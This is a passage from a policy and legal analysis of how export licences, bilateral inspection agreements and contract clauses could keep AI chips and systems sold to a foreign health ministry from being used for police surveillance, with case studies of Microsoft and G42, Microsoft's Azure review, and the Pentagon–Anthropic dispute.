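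Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told bona fide operators who otherwise followed the regulations that they did not have to stop existing operations. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. The threat of restrictions may well work on operators who plan to buy the next generation of chips, but those who already have all the chips they need have less to lose.

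### Where a licence, and so a condition, is possible

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restored older licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS lists because of national security concerns, missile technology concerns and arms embargoes. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere.

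As a result, the health ministry's address largely decides whether BIS can impose the safeguards:

- In Malaysia, a ministry that runs its own chips needs a licensed shipment, so BIS can attach conditions on use and inspection.
- If an American cloud company runs the chips in Malaysia, the shipment needs no licence as long as the exporter reports it. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, puts the first monthly reporting date at 1 December 2026.
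- In Chile, which is in none of these groups, a medical system normally needs no licence, and BIS has nothing to attach a condition to.

The exemption for American companies makes sense if the main danger is smuggling, because the US government can sue or prosecute them in its own courts. That power does less to prevent misuse by a legitimate customer, because an American cloud company may know little more about what a customer's own model is doing than the Malaysian state data centre would.

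In the five countries, lending chips to the police might require a separate licence, since the police are a new end user and face matching is a new end use. This may depend on who administers the chips. If the interior ministry takes 300 chips and administers them itself, that looks like a transfer. If its staff only send jobs to chips that the data centre still runs, the arrangement looks more like the cloud services that BIS has long left uncontrolled. BIS can avoid this uncertainty by stating in the original licence that no other ministry may run jobs on the chips, whether directly or through the data centre.

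The Commerce Department also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This gives governments a reason to accept inspections, but the threat concerns Chinese access to computing and has little to do with how a state treats its own citizens.

### The data centre guidelines of January 2025

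The AI Diffusion Rule also came closer than any other US regulation so far to combining both safeguards. A few months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created validated end user (VEU) approval for data centres in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An approved data centre could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Approval required the consent of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and the data centre's government might have to give assurances and help with site visits.

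In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added detailed guidelines in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. They made the operator responsible for ensuring that nobody used controlled items for certain purposes, including "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", censorship and abusive genetic analysis. They also required a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so, logs of use, and yearly certification by an outside assessor. If the interior ministry had borrowed an approved data centre's chips at night, some of these duties would have done far more than others to expose it.

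| Duty in the guidelines | What the operator had to do | Would it reveal face matching on 300 borrowed chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip reports | Count the chips at each site every 1 February and 1 August, and account for losses, failures, relocation and resale | No, because the chips are still in Hall 2 |
| Usage records | Generate logs of use, and monitor fine-tuning and outside programs' access to models | Yes, if the logs cover every job on the chips |
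| Record-keeping | Keep all records on the conditions for five years and show them to BIS on request | Only if BIS asks for the right ones |
| Security certification | Have an assessor accredited for US government cloud services certify the site's security every year | Probably not, if the police have valid passwords |
| Self-reporting | Tell BIS whenever the site fails to meet a requirement | Only if the operator reports itself |

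The outside assessor examined security, while the operator monitored use. A strict assessor could have confirmed that the server hall had no windows and that guards could respond to an alarm within 15 minutes, and still have certified it even if the police ran their own jobs there every night. BIS could audit the records, but it has few officers abroad. A better version would have had the assessor examine the usage logs as well.

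The surveillance wording would have been as hard to audit as any general human-rights clause, because BIS would have had to show that face matching was arbitrary even though national law permitted it.

Other parts of the guidelines fit a state buyer badly. The operator needed procedures to prevent seizure of the chips, but a state data centre could hardly resist its own government. A company approved for a single country could qualify only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. It could lose its status if either government ended that arrangement, so a hospital system's supply of chips would have depended on relations between the two governments.

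The November 2026 rule almost certainly abolished these guidelines. BIS had introduced them through the AI Diffusion Rule, and they were still in the regulations in August 2026. The new rule rescinds the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule and amends the part that contained the guidelines. Gayed, writing in an investment newsletter, says BIS removed the data centre VEU framework from section 748.15. If that is right, the 2024 programme has gone too. Morrison Foerster is more cautious and says the rule repeals "most" of the Diffusion Rule. A data centre that was hoping for VEU status should ask BIS whether any of the earlier programme survives. The half-yearly chip reports no longer look like a standing duty, though BIS could still require them in an individual licence.

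The repeal also removed the controls on the weights of advanced closed models. The guidelines had required approved data centres to get permission before training such models outside a list of close allies, and to keep the weights on dedicated machines. A copy of a model that leaves Hall 2 is therefore covered mainly by the contract and the attestation, unless another control applies because of the recipient or the purpose.

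### Chip sales to China and licences for the Gulf

For chip exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security relies on conditions that the exporter must meet before shipment. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. To qualify, chips must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are within both limits, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds them.

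The text in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If a company ships 400,000 H200s for use in the United States, it can send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. It must also show that the sales will not divert factory capacity from American orders. These conditions protect American supply, and a company could meet them even if all the chips it exported went to police data centres.

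Two of the other conditions concern use. The sale must not breach existing controls on end uses and end users, and the buyer must apply rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must also test the chips' performance in the United States before export, but these tests can't show what the chips will later compute. The exporter does give BIS the certification described earlier, which lists the intended remote customers. An inspector who later obtained the data centre's account list could compare it with the customers named in the certification.

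Much less is public about licences for the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It said both must meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not set these out. At roughly 60,000 TPP a chip, about 200 GB300s reach the threshold in the November rule. That is less than 1 per cent of either company's allowance, so a very small share of such a fleet's spare capacity is enough to reach the threshold.

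Governments have a case for keeping some conditions secret, since a smuggler could use a description of alarms and camera positions. US law also generally keeps licence information confidential unless its release serves the national interest. But the case for secrecy is weak for the list of excluded uses. Most of the recent allegations that reached NSO Group came from outsiders, who can't recognise the breach of a condition they have never seen. If the public knew that a licence barred police use, for example, a reporter who found a police tender for face-matching software at the licensed site could recognise a possible breach and report it. G42, a buyer, has publicly described its own controls, but that doesn't tell outsiders what the licence forbids.

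### How European and Chinese controls differ

EU law comes closer to addressing the health ministry's problem because it takes account of what a state may do to its own people. Article 5 of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods covers cyber-surveillance tools not on the control list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that a tool may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence.

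The EU regulation limits this to items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through their data. Face-matching software for street cameras may qualify, depending on its design. Medical summarisers and general-purpose chips don't, even if detectives use them every day. The test would therefore be most useful if the interior ministry bought its software openly from a European company, and least useful if it quietly used the health ministry's system.

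Without the words "specially designed", the human-rights test would also cover general-purpose AI. Exporters would have to consider possible repression in every sale of a chatbot or a server, and many would apply for licences to be safe. A narrower change would apply the test to general-purpose systems only above a certain size, or only when the buyer is a police force or security service or shares a building with one. Under the buyer rule, the health ministry's order would get a closer look because the ministry shares a building with such an agency.

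The EU is also more open about its licensing. It publishes yearly figures on licence applications for cyber-surveillance items, including the destinations and the decisions. The figures don't include the conditions imposed on a buyer, but researchers can use them to see how often governments refuse licences.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. An exporter would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to offer access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that companies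 must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The Chinese draft would control the movement of models but not their remote use. The November rule tightens control of remote computing just as the United States drops its controls on model weights. If the health ministry in Malaysia ran a restricted Chinese model on American chips in Hall 2, it would need American permission for the chips, and under the draft its supplier would need Chinese permission for the model. Neither requirement would apply if the Chinese company hosted the model in China and the ministry's doctors used it over the network. A buyer could therefore avoid inspection by using a hosted model, but it would have to send its patients' records to another country.

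One of China's stated aims is to prevent misuse. An exporting state also has other interests, such as protecting its companies' technology, and a buyer may suspect that inspections serve those interests as much as the stated aim. The buyer has more reason to accept a foreign inspector if an agreement limits what the inspector may collect and who may see it.

### Earlier agreements on inspection

States have accepted such limits before. Under section 505 of the US Foreign Assistance Act, governments that receive American military aid must let US representatives observe how they use the equipment. American agreements on civilian nuclear trade require the partner to keep material in peaceful use and to get US consent before passing it on. The safeguards last as long as the partner holds the material, which is a useful precedent for chips that are still in use after their licence expires.

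In 2004 the United States and China also agreed on a procedure for US inspectors to visit Chinese buyers, and China's commerce ministry helps to arrange the visits. The record there is less encouraging, because BIS completed only a small number of checks and failed to carry out some it had planned. An agreement can permit inspections, but someone still has to fund them and ensure they take place.

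All three precedents mainly concern things inspectors can count or recognise on sight. An AI agreement also has to give inspectors access to records of use, some of which involve hospital patients or state secrets. Two governments are unlikely to negotiate such an agreement from scratch for a $25 million sale. They could instead sign one general agreement and add a short annex for each system, with that system's attestation attached.

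### Model terms for a bilateral agreement

For the health ministry's system, such an agreement might contain the following terms:

1. **Scope.** The agreement covers each system listed in the annexes, for as long as the system runs. Both governments publish the permitted and excluded uses, but may keep security details secret.
2. **Local law.** The host state will not order the signatories of an attestation to break it. If its government proposes a law that would have this effect, it tells the exporting state at least 90 days before the law applies to a listed system.
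3. **Entry.** An accredited auditor may enter the site on two days' notice, and twice a year without notice. She may test chips, copy coded usage records and interview staff in private.
4. **Notice.** The exporting state notifies only the host's data-protection authority, which will not warn the data centre or any ministry before the agreed time.
5. **Patients' data.** Names stay with the hospitals' records office. The auditor may take away hashes, counts and coded entries that support a finding, and deletes the entries a year after the case closes.
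6. **Use of findings.** Neither government uses what the auditor collects for intelligence, immigration control or commercial advantage.
7. **Joint committee.** Each government appoints three members, at least one of whom is a technical specialist. The committee approves the list of auditors, decides on requests for a change of use within 30 days, and publishes a yearly summary of inspections.
8. **Deadlock.** If the committee can't agree, inspections continue and the disputed new use remains forbidden. An expert whom both sides chose in advance reports on disputed facts within 30 days.
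9. **Reciprocity.** The host state's auditors may inspect the servers in the exporting country that receive logs, readings or fault reports from the system. If the host state's companies sell AI to the exporting state, the same terms apply in the other direction.

The fourth term is meant to keep the interior ministry from learning of a visit in advance. It works only if the data-protection authority can keep a secret from the cabinet. If the two governments doubt that it can, they have to rely more on the unannounced visits and the auditor's own copies of the log hashes.

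The sixth term is the hardest for a buyer to verify. An American official who learns from the logs that a foreign army hospital is unusually busy could pass that on, and the buyer would probably never find out. The fifth term gives better protection, because an official can't misuse details that the auditor never took out of the building. For a health ministry, the two terms together may be enough. A defence ministry would probably insist that the auditor work only on the ministry's own machines and leave with only a signed answer to an agreed list of questions.

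A committee with three members from each side can split evenly, and one government may want it to. Without the eighth term, the host state could stop an inspection by disagreeing about the auditor's mandate, or the exporting state could leave a request to translate discharge letters unanswered for a year. The default favours inspection and the existing list of uses. This is somewhat unfair to a buyer who wants new uses, so the committee could let harmless ones begin after 30 days if they involve no new users, data or tools.

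Full reciprocity is unlikely at first. Few governments would let foreign auditors into their hospitals just because another country had done so, and most buyers export no AI to the United States that would need inspecting. But buyers have good reason to want the right to examine the seller's servers. If Hall 2 sends readings to a company in California, the health ministry's government could use that right to check what the company keeps and whom it shares it with. The seller isn't a party to the agreement, so its government would have to make this access a condition of the licence, or the buyer would have to obtain it by contract.

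The second term may help if a new law lets the police demand medical summaries, the event that the attestation handled worst. The health ministry can't defy its parliament, but the parliament can ratify a treaty containing the term. Dutch courts set aside statutes that conflict with treaty provisions binding on everyone. In a country with a similar constitution, the data centre's director would have a legal ground to refuse the police if the term were precise enough for a judge to apply. In Britain, a later statute would generally prevail in court, so the police would get the summaries, but the exporting state would have had 90 days to object.

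## Writing the safeguards into company contracts

Few sales will be covered by an agreement between governments, and a medical system sold to a country such as Chile normally needs no export licence. Without either, the seller has to rely on its contract with the health ministry to get an auditor into Hall 2 and to obtain a remedy if the police use the system.

### Turning the attestation into contract terms

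The contract must first make the attestation part of the agreement by attaching it as an annex and stating that the annex forms part of the contract. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. If the contract mentions the attestation only in its introduction ("the ministry has supplied a statement of intended use") and ends with the usual clause that the written contract is the parties' entire agreement, the ministry can answer the seller's complaint about face matching by saying that the statement was only background. The contract should also give the attestation priority over the seller's standard terms, which may allow any "internal use" by the customer.

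A warranty is a promise that a fact is true, and the seller can claim compensation if it is false. Some weak drafts cover only the day of signature, which leaves the seller with no claim if the police get accounts a year later. Others cover only what the ministry knew, which leaves the seller with no claim if the data centre's director gave the police accounts without telling the health minister. The contract should therefore require the ministry to repeat the warranty every six months and hold it liable even if it didn't know the warranty was false. The ministry should also promise separately to keep to the attested use.

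Many commercial contracts let a seller "verify compliance on reasonable notice". Under that wording, the director can offer the auditor a meeting and a slide presentation but refuse to show her the account list. The attestation already specifies the hall, the records and the notice period. The contract has to add who pays, who receives the findings, and what happens if the director turns the auditor away. If refusing entry is itself a breach, the seller doesn't have to prove what the auditor would have found.

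An audit right also needs a duty to keep logs. If the contract lets the auditor see only "existing records," the buyer can decide which records exist. An administrator could switch off logging to save disk space without breaching the contract, leaving the auditor with six weeks of entries instead of the two years she expected. The contract should require the buyer to create the logs, keep them for a fixed time, report any gap, and stop all deletion once someone asks about a possible breach.

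The attestation requires 30 days' notice of a planned change of use, but the contract has to specify what happens if the seller doesn't reply. Otherwise the ministry could send its notice to a salesman who has left the company, wait a month, and argue that the seller had accepted the police as users. The contract should give an address for notices and treat silence as a refusal. To be fair to the ministry, the contract should also set a deadline for the seller's answer.

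If the ministry buys through a local reseller, the seller may have no contract with the ministry. A weak reseller agreement requires only that the reseller "comply with export laws". It lacks a flow-down clause, which would require the reseller to impose the same terms on its customers and subcontractors. Without that clause, a maintenance technician who has signed nothing might copy the model weights during a repair. Everyone who installs, repairs or runs the machines therefore has to accept the terms on access, copying and logging before they start work. The seller would also have nobody to sue if the reseller went bankrupt. A short direct agreement between the seller and the ministry solves that problem.

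Survival clauses keep some duties in force after the contract ends. The attestation extends the right to inspect for as long as the system runs, but in a weak draft, the logging duty ends with a three-year support contract. From the fourth year, the auditor can still inspect, but no one is required to keep the logs.

### When the buyer is a government

A government buyer will want secrecy, and some of it is reasonable. But a standard confidentiality clause allows disclosure only where the law requires it, so an auditor who voluntarily told BIS about suspicious jobs run at night could breach the contract. The clause needs an exception for such reports. The seller's local engineers may face a harder problem, because if they hold a security clearance from the buyer's state, they may commit a crime by telling head office what the police are running. The contract can declare in advance that the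 logs and audit findings are not state secrets, provided an official with the power to decide this signs it.

State immunity is the rule that one state's courts do not judge another state. Most exporting countries no longer apply it to ordinary trade. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, American courts can hear claims over a foreign state's commercial activity if the activity has a sufficient link to the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992) that whether a transaction is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose, so even a contract to buy bullets is commercial. The purchase of the 1,000 chips would probably qualify too. But the ministry could argue that the seller's complaint is really about police work, which the Court treated as a sovereign activity in *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993). A written waiver of immunity avoids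 that argument.

The seller also needs a way to collect any money it is awarded. Courts generally protect embassies and military property from creditors, and a health ministry may own little else abroad. A contract that waives immunity only from "legal proceedings" can leave the seller with a judgment it cannot enforce. The contract also needs a waiver that covers enforcement against commercial property. A better option is a guarantee from a bank in a third country that pays a fixed sum once a tribunal finds a breach.

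The choice of governing law matters because the buyer's parliament can change the buyer's law. If local law governs the contract, a statute that gives the police access to medical summaries may also cancel the buyer's promise to keep the police out. Choosing a third country's law prevents this, though it won't stop the data centre's director from obeying a police order. Oil companies have long asked host states for "stabilisation clauses", which freeze the law for a project or compensate the company if it changes. A health ministry would be unwise to promise compensation for its parliament's decisions. It could more easily accept a clause that excuses it from damages if it reports the new law on time.

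Arbitration replaces both sides' courts with a private panel. More than 170 states have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards with limited exceptions. An arbitration clause can fail if the public body that signed it lacked the authority to agree to arbitration. In Saudi Arabia, for example, public bodies generally need the prime minister's approval. Choosing a panel can take months, and an administrator could delete logs in that time, so the contract should let an emergency arbitrator order the ministry to preserve its records. It should also let a technical expert decide factual questions, such as which account started a job. Because arbitration is usually private, the parties should agree to publish the result, or the public may never learn that the police used a hospital system.

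### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

The best-known contract of this kind is the "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which Microsoft and G42, the Abu Dhabi technology company, announced in April 2024 with their $1.5 billion partnership. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments and gave both governments assurances (Microsoft 2024). The companies promised to follow best practice in developing and deploying AI securely and responsibly, and to comply with US and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

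The companies have not published the text, so the public knows much less about how anyone checks these promises. According to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), the two companies were carrying out their commitments by September 2024 "with support and oversight" from both governments. That oversight could mean inspections or an occasional meeting. Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that it could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London, and so would not depend on the Emirati courts. This is sensible drafting, but Microsoft would be penalizing a partner in which it had invested $1.5 billion.

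The clearest change at G42 concerned its suppliers. Winter-Levy (2024) writes in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the company had reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, and that Microsoft still waited a long time for export licences. The wait suggests that Washington's power to refuse the chips contributed at least as much to the change as the contract did.

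G42 has since announced its own assurance framework. Its subsidiary Core42 provides Abu Dhabi government departments with a cloud service built on Microsoft's Azure, according to the emirate's Department of Government Enablement. A police force and a health service could therefore use the same cloud, like the two ministries in the state data centre. Neither Microsoft nor G42 has published any audit findings under the 2024 agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement would catch one department using a system meant for another.

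### Microsoft's review of an Israeli unit's use of Azure

Microsoft has had to enforce its terms against a government customer elsewhere. In May 2025, after media reports and complaints from employees, it published the findings of a first review of how Israel's defence ministry used its products. With help from an outside firm, it interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and found no breach. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

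On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use. Nine days after the report, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants.

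The reviewers read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the unit's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers not to access their content in such investigations. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company's records supported elements of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He also thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

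Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services, but left others, such as cybersecurity, running. By then, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, according to an extract from *The Guardian* in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Several campaign groups complained in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure* that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active.

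The case is a hard test of contract terms that lack an audit right. Microsoft ran the servers, had a written prohibition and could cut the customer off, yet its first review found nothing and its second relied on a newspaper's reporting. Storage bills show how much data a customer keeps, but not whether it consists of phone recordings or hospital scans. An independent auditor with the right to examine a coded list of data sources might have been able to tell without anyone listening to a call. The Israeli ministry might well have refused such a term.

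Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that nobody working on the second review saw the content, and adds that Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that the contents of the data remain unexamined. Microsoft's follow-up steps include stricter checks before national security contracts, periodic policy reviews, more guidance for staff and an anonymous channel for their concerns. Microsoft is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some foreign markets, which *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported as part of tighter controls on work with security agencies. These steps concern Microsoft's own procedures,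 and none gives it a new right to check what a customer does.

The cut-off may also have had an unintended effect. The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* reported in October 2026 that the restrictions were complicating the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. The defendant has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. A contract can reduce this risk by preserving read-only access to records after a service stops.

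### The Pentagon's refusal of use restrictions

Israel's defence ministry had at least accepted Microsoft's terms. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, refused similar terms from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

The department had used a special version of Claude since March 2025, through Anthropic's partners. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called this "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model. The software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

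In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", for itself and its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. His argument has some force, since voters can hold an elected government, but not a software company, to account for military decisions.

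Anthropic refused the final demand on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk.

Courts in California and Washington ruled in opposite ways on two parallel designations made under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, though it accepted that the department could choose another vendor. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

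Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

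Whatever the court decides, a foreign ministry can now ask any American seller why it should sign restrictions that the seller's own government rejected. The seller can answer that, under an "all lawful uses" clause, the police could use the hospital system as soon as parliament allowed it. That answer will be more persuasive if a US licence requires the same restriction, because the ministry then can't get looser terms from another American company.

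### The seller's conflict of interest

The seller's own interests may also keep it from enforcing the terms. If it reports the health ministry, it may lose the support fees, the next order and other customers who don't want a supplier that reports them. Suppose these losses come to $5 million, while a seller that stays silent faces a $20 million penalty if someone else uncovers the breach. A seller that cared only about money would report when

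chance of discovery × $20 million > $5 million,

which means a chance above 25 per cent. If only one hidden breach in ten comes to light, the expected penalty is $2 million and silence pays. Even a penalty of $50 million, twice the price of the chips, would only match the cost of reporting. It would be more effective to raise the chance of discovery, for instance by having the auditor send her findings to BIS on the same day as to the seller.

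A seller that had to pay for every breach by its customer would have a reason not to look for breaches. Contracts should instead penalise a seller for failing to collect the agreed evidence or for withholding it, and spare one that reports promptly.

Insurance could help, because an insurer that covers the seller's losses has its own money at stake. The insurer could ask for a yearly audit and charge more without one. But a policy that also paid the penalty for not reporting a breach would remove the seller's reason to report it, so the policy should exclude any breach the seller knew about and hid. Insurers would also have trouble pricing these policies, since few cases of misuse have become public.

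Public finance can reduce what it costs a seller to report a breach. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) proposes requiring companies in the American AI Exports Program to follow national security safeguards scaled to their place in the AI supply chain. It would reserve public money for strategically important exports that the market would not deliver by itself. A government export-credit agency could go further and cover most of the seller's loss from reporting. If it covered $4 million of the $5 million, reporting would cost the seller $1 million, which is less than the $2 million expected penalty for silence, even with a one-in-ten chance of discovery. The agency should pay only after an accredited auditor confirms the breach, because a seller might otherwise allege misuse to get out of an unprofitable contract. Its officials would also need some independence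 from colleagues whose job is to promote exports.

### Sample clauses for the health ministry

The following clauses assume a direct sale with no agreement between the two governments. The ministry's lawyers will probably resist the waiver of immunity and the bank guarantee most strongly. If the seller can keep only one, it should keep the guarantee, because it can collect on it without searching for the state's property abroad.

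1. The attestation in Annex 1 is part of this contract and prevails over every other document between the parties.
2. The Ministry of Health and the State Data Centre ("the buyer") promise that every statement in the attestation is true. They confirm this in writing every six months and with each new order.
3. The buyer keeps the application and model server logs running, stores each entry for at least two years, and reports any gap within one working day.
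4. The buyer admits the accredited auditor as the attestation provides, and pays a fixed yearly fee into a pool that neither side controls. The auditor sends her findings to the buyer, the seller and BIS on the same day. Refusing her entry is a breach.
5. Once anyone named in clause 4 asks in writing about a possible breach, neither side deletes or moves the records concerned until the matter is closed. They stay readable even if the seller stops a service.
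6. The buyer sends requests for a change of use to the address in Annex 2. The seller answers within two working days if the change adds no new users, data or tools, and otherwise within 30 days. Silence means no.
7. Nobody installs, repairs or operates the system before accepting the attestation's limits on access and copying, and the logging duties in clause 3. A reseller delivers only to Hall 2 and gives the seller the delivery records. Each party answers for the subcontractors it chooses.
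8. Both sides keep patients' names and security details secret. The logs and audit findings are not state secrets. Anyone may report a suspected breach to BIS or the data-protection authority.
9. If a new law or court order forces the buyer to break the attestation, and the buyer reports this within five working days, it owes no damages for obeying. The seller may then stop supplying updates and support.
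10. The seller reports a likely breach to BIS within five working days of learning of it. If it doesn't, it pays its support fees for the period of silence into the auditors' pool.
11. Swiss law governs this contract, and three arbitrators in Geneva decide disputes. An emergency arbitrator may order either side to preserve records. The expert named in Annex 3 decides technical facts within 30 days. The parties publish the outcome without patients' names or security details.
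12. The buyer has the approvals it needs to accept arbitration. The state waives immunity from arbitration, from related court proceedings and from enforcement against its commercial property. The waiver does not cover embassies, military property or hospitals.
13. A bank in a third country guarantees $2.5 million, which it pays to the seller if the arbitrators find a serious breach.
14. The seller suspends the system or its support for a suspected breach only by the steps in Annex 4.
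15. Clauses 1, 3 to 8, 10 to 12 and 14 continue for as long as the system runs, even if the rest of the contract has ended.

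## Responding to a breach, and protecting the buyer from arbitrary cut-off

Annex 4 of the contract has to set out the steps between a suspicious log entry and a suspension of the system. Without agreed steps, the seller can only ignore the police or switch off a service that hospitals use all day. If a doctor needs five extra minutes to read a thick file herself, then at 200,000 summaries a day a suspension would take up about 16,700 hours of doctors' time every working day, or the full shifts of some 2,100 doctors. A written question takes up an official's afternoon. Each step should therefore require more evidence the more harm it would do if taken by mistake.

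### Eight steps

| Step | Evidence that suffices | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A pattern in the logs that the auditor can't explain | The auditor, the seller or BIS | Answer within five working days |
| Preservation of logs | The query itself | Nobody, because the duty starts automatically | At once |
| Targeted audit | No answer, or one that the records contradict | The auditor | Two days' notice |
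| Correction | A breach is more likely than not | The auditor names the fault and the buyer proposes the remedy | 14 days |
| Limits on functions | Clear evidence that someone is misusing a function and will probably continue | The auditor, subject to the technical expert's review | Within a day, with a provisional review in 72 hours |
| Suspension | A serious breach, confirmed by the expert, that narrower limits have not stopped | An emergency arbitrator | 30 days' notice |
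| Termination | Deliberate or repeated breaches, or continued refusal of inspections | The full panel of arbitrators | Months |
| Penalties | Proof of a false statement or an unreported change | BIS or a court, and the arbitrators for the bank guarantee | Months or years |

Logs have to be preserved from the moment the query is sent, because the query also alerts whoever is at fault, who could then delete entries. The auditor's copies of the log hashes would reveal a deletion but could not restore the entries.

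A correction removes the cause of a breach, such as a shared password. A limit switches off one function, such as batch jobs, while doctors still receive their summaries. If someone is in immediate danger, the auditor could impose a limit before visiting. The function should come back automatically unless the expert upholds the limit within 72 hours. Without that deadline, the side that wanted the function off would benefit from every delay.

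The seller can start a query but can't suspend the system alone, because its own government may press it to find a breach.

### What the seller can do after delivery

| Step | Hosted system | Customer-operated system | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Yes | Yes | Only if a contract identifies the buyer |
| Preservation of logs | The seller keeps its own logs, and the buyer keeps the application's | The buyer's staff must do it | Usually no log exists |
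| Targeted audit | The seller's records at once, the buyer's by consent | Needs entry to the site | Only at a site under contract |
| Correction | The seller can change settings itself | The buyer's staff make the change and the auditor checks it | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain |
| Limits on functions | Within minutes | Only if the buyer cooperates or the software has a remote control | No |
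| Suspension | Within minutes | The seller can stop updates and support, but the chips keep running | No |
| Termination | Ends access | Ends the contract, not necessarily the use | Ends the licence on paper |
| Penalties | Yes | Yes, if the seller or a court can reach the buyer's assets | Only if someone can identify the user |

A seller could gain more control over a customer-operated system by supplying software that stops working unless the seller renews a digital key each month. The health ministry would then own 1,000 chips that a foreign company could disable by not renewing the key. Buyers of hosted systems already face the risk that the seller will cut them off.

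### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government went straight to a worldwide cut-off of two hosted models. The case shows how sudden withdrawal affects customers, but it doesn't test the eight steps, because no buyer had broken an attestation.

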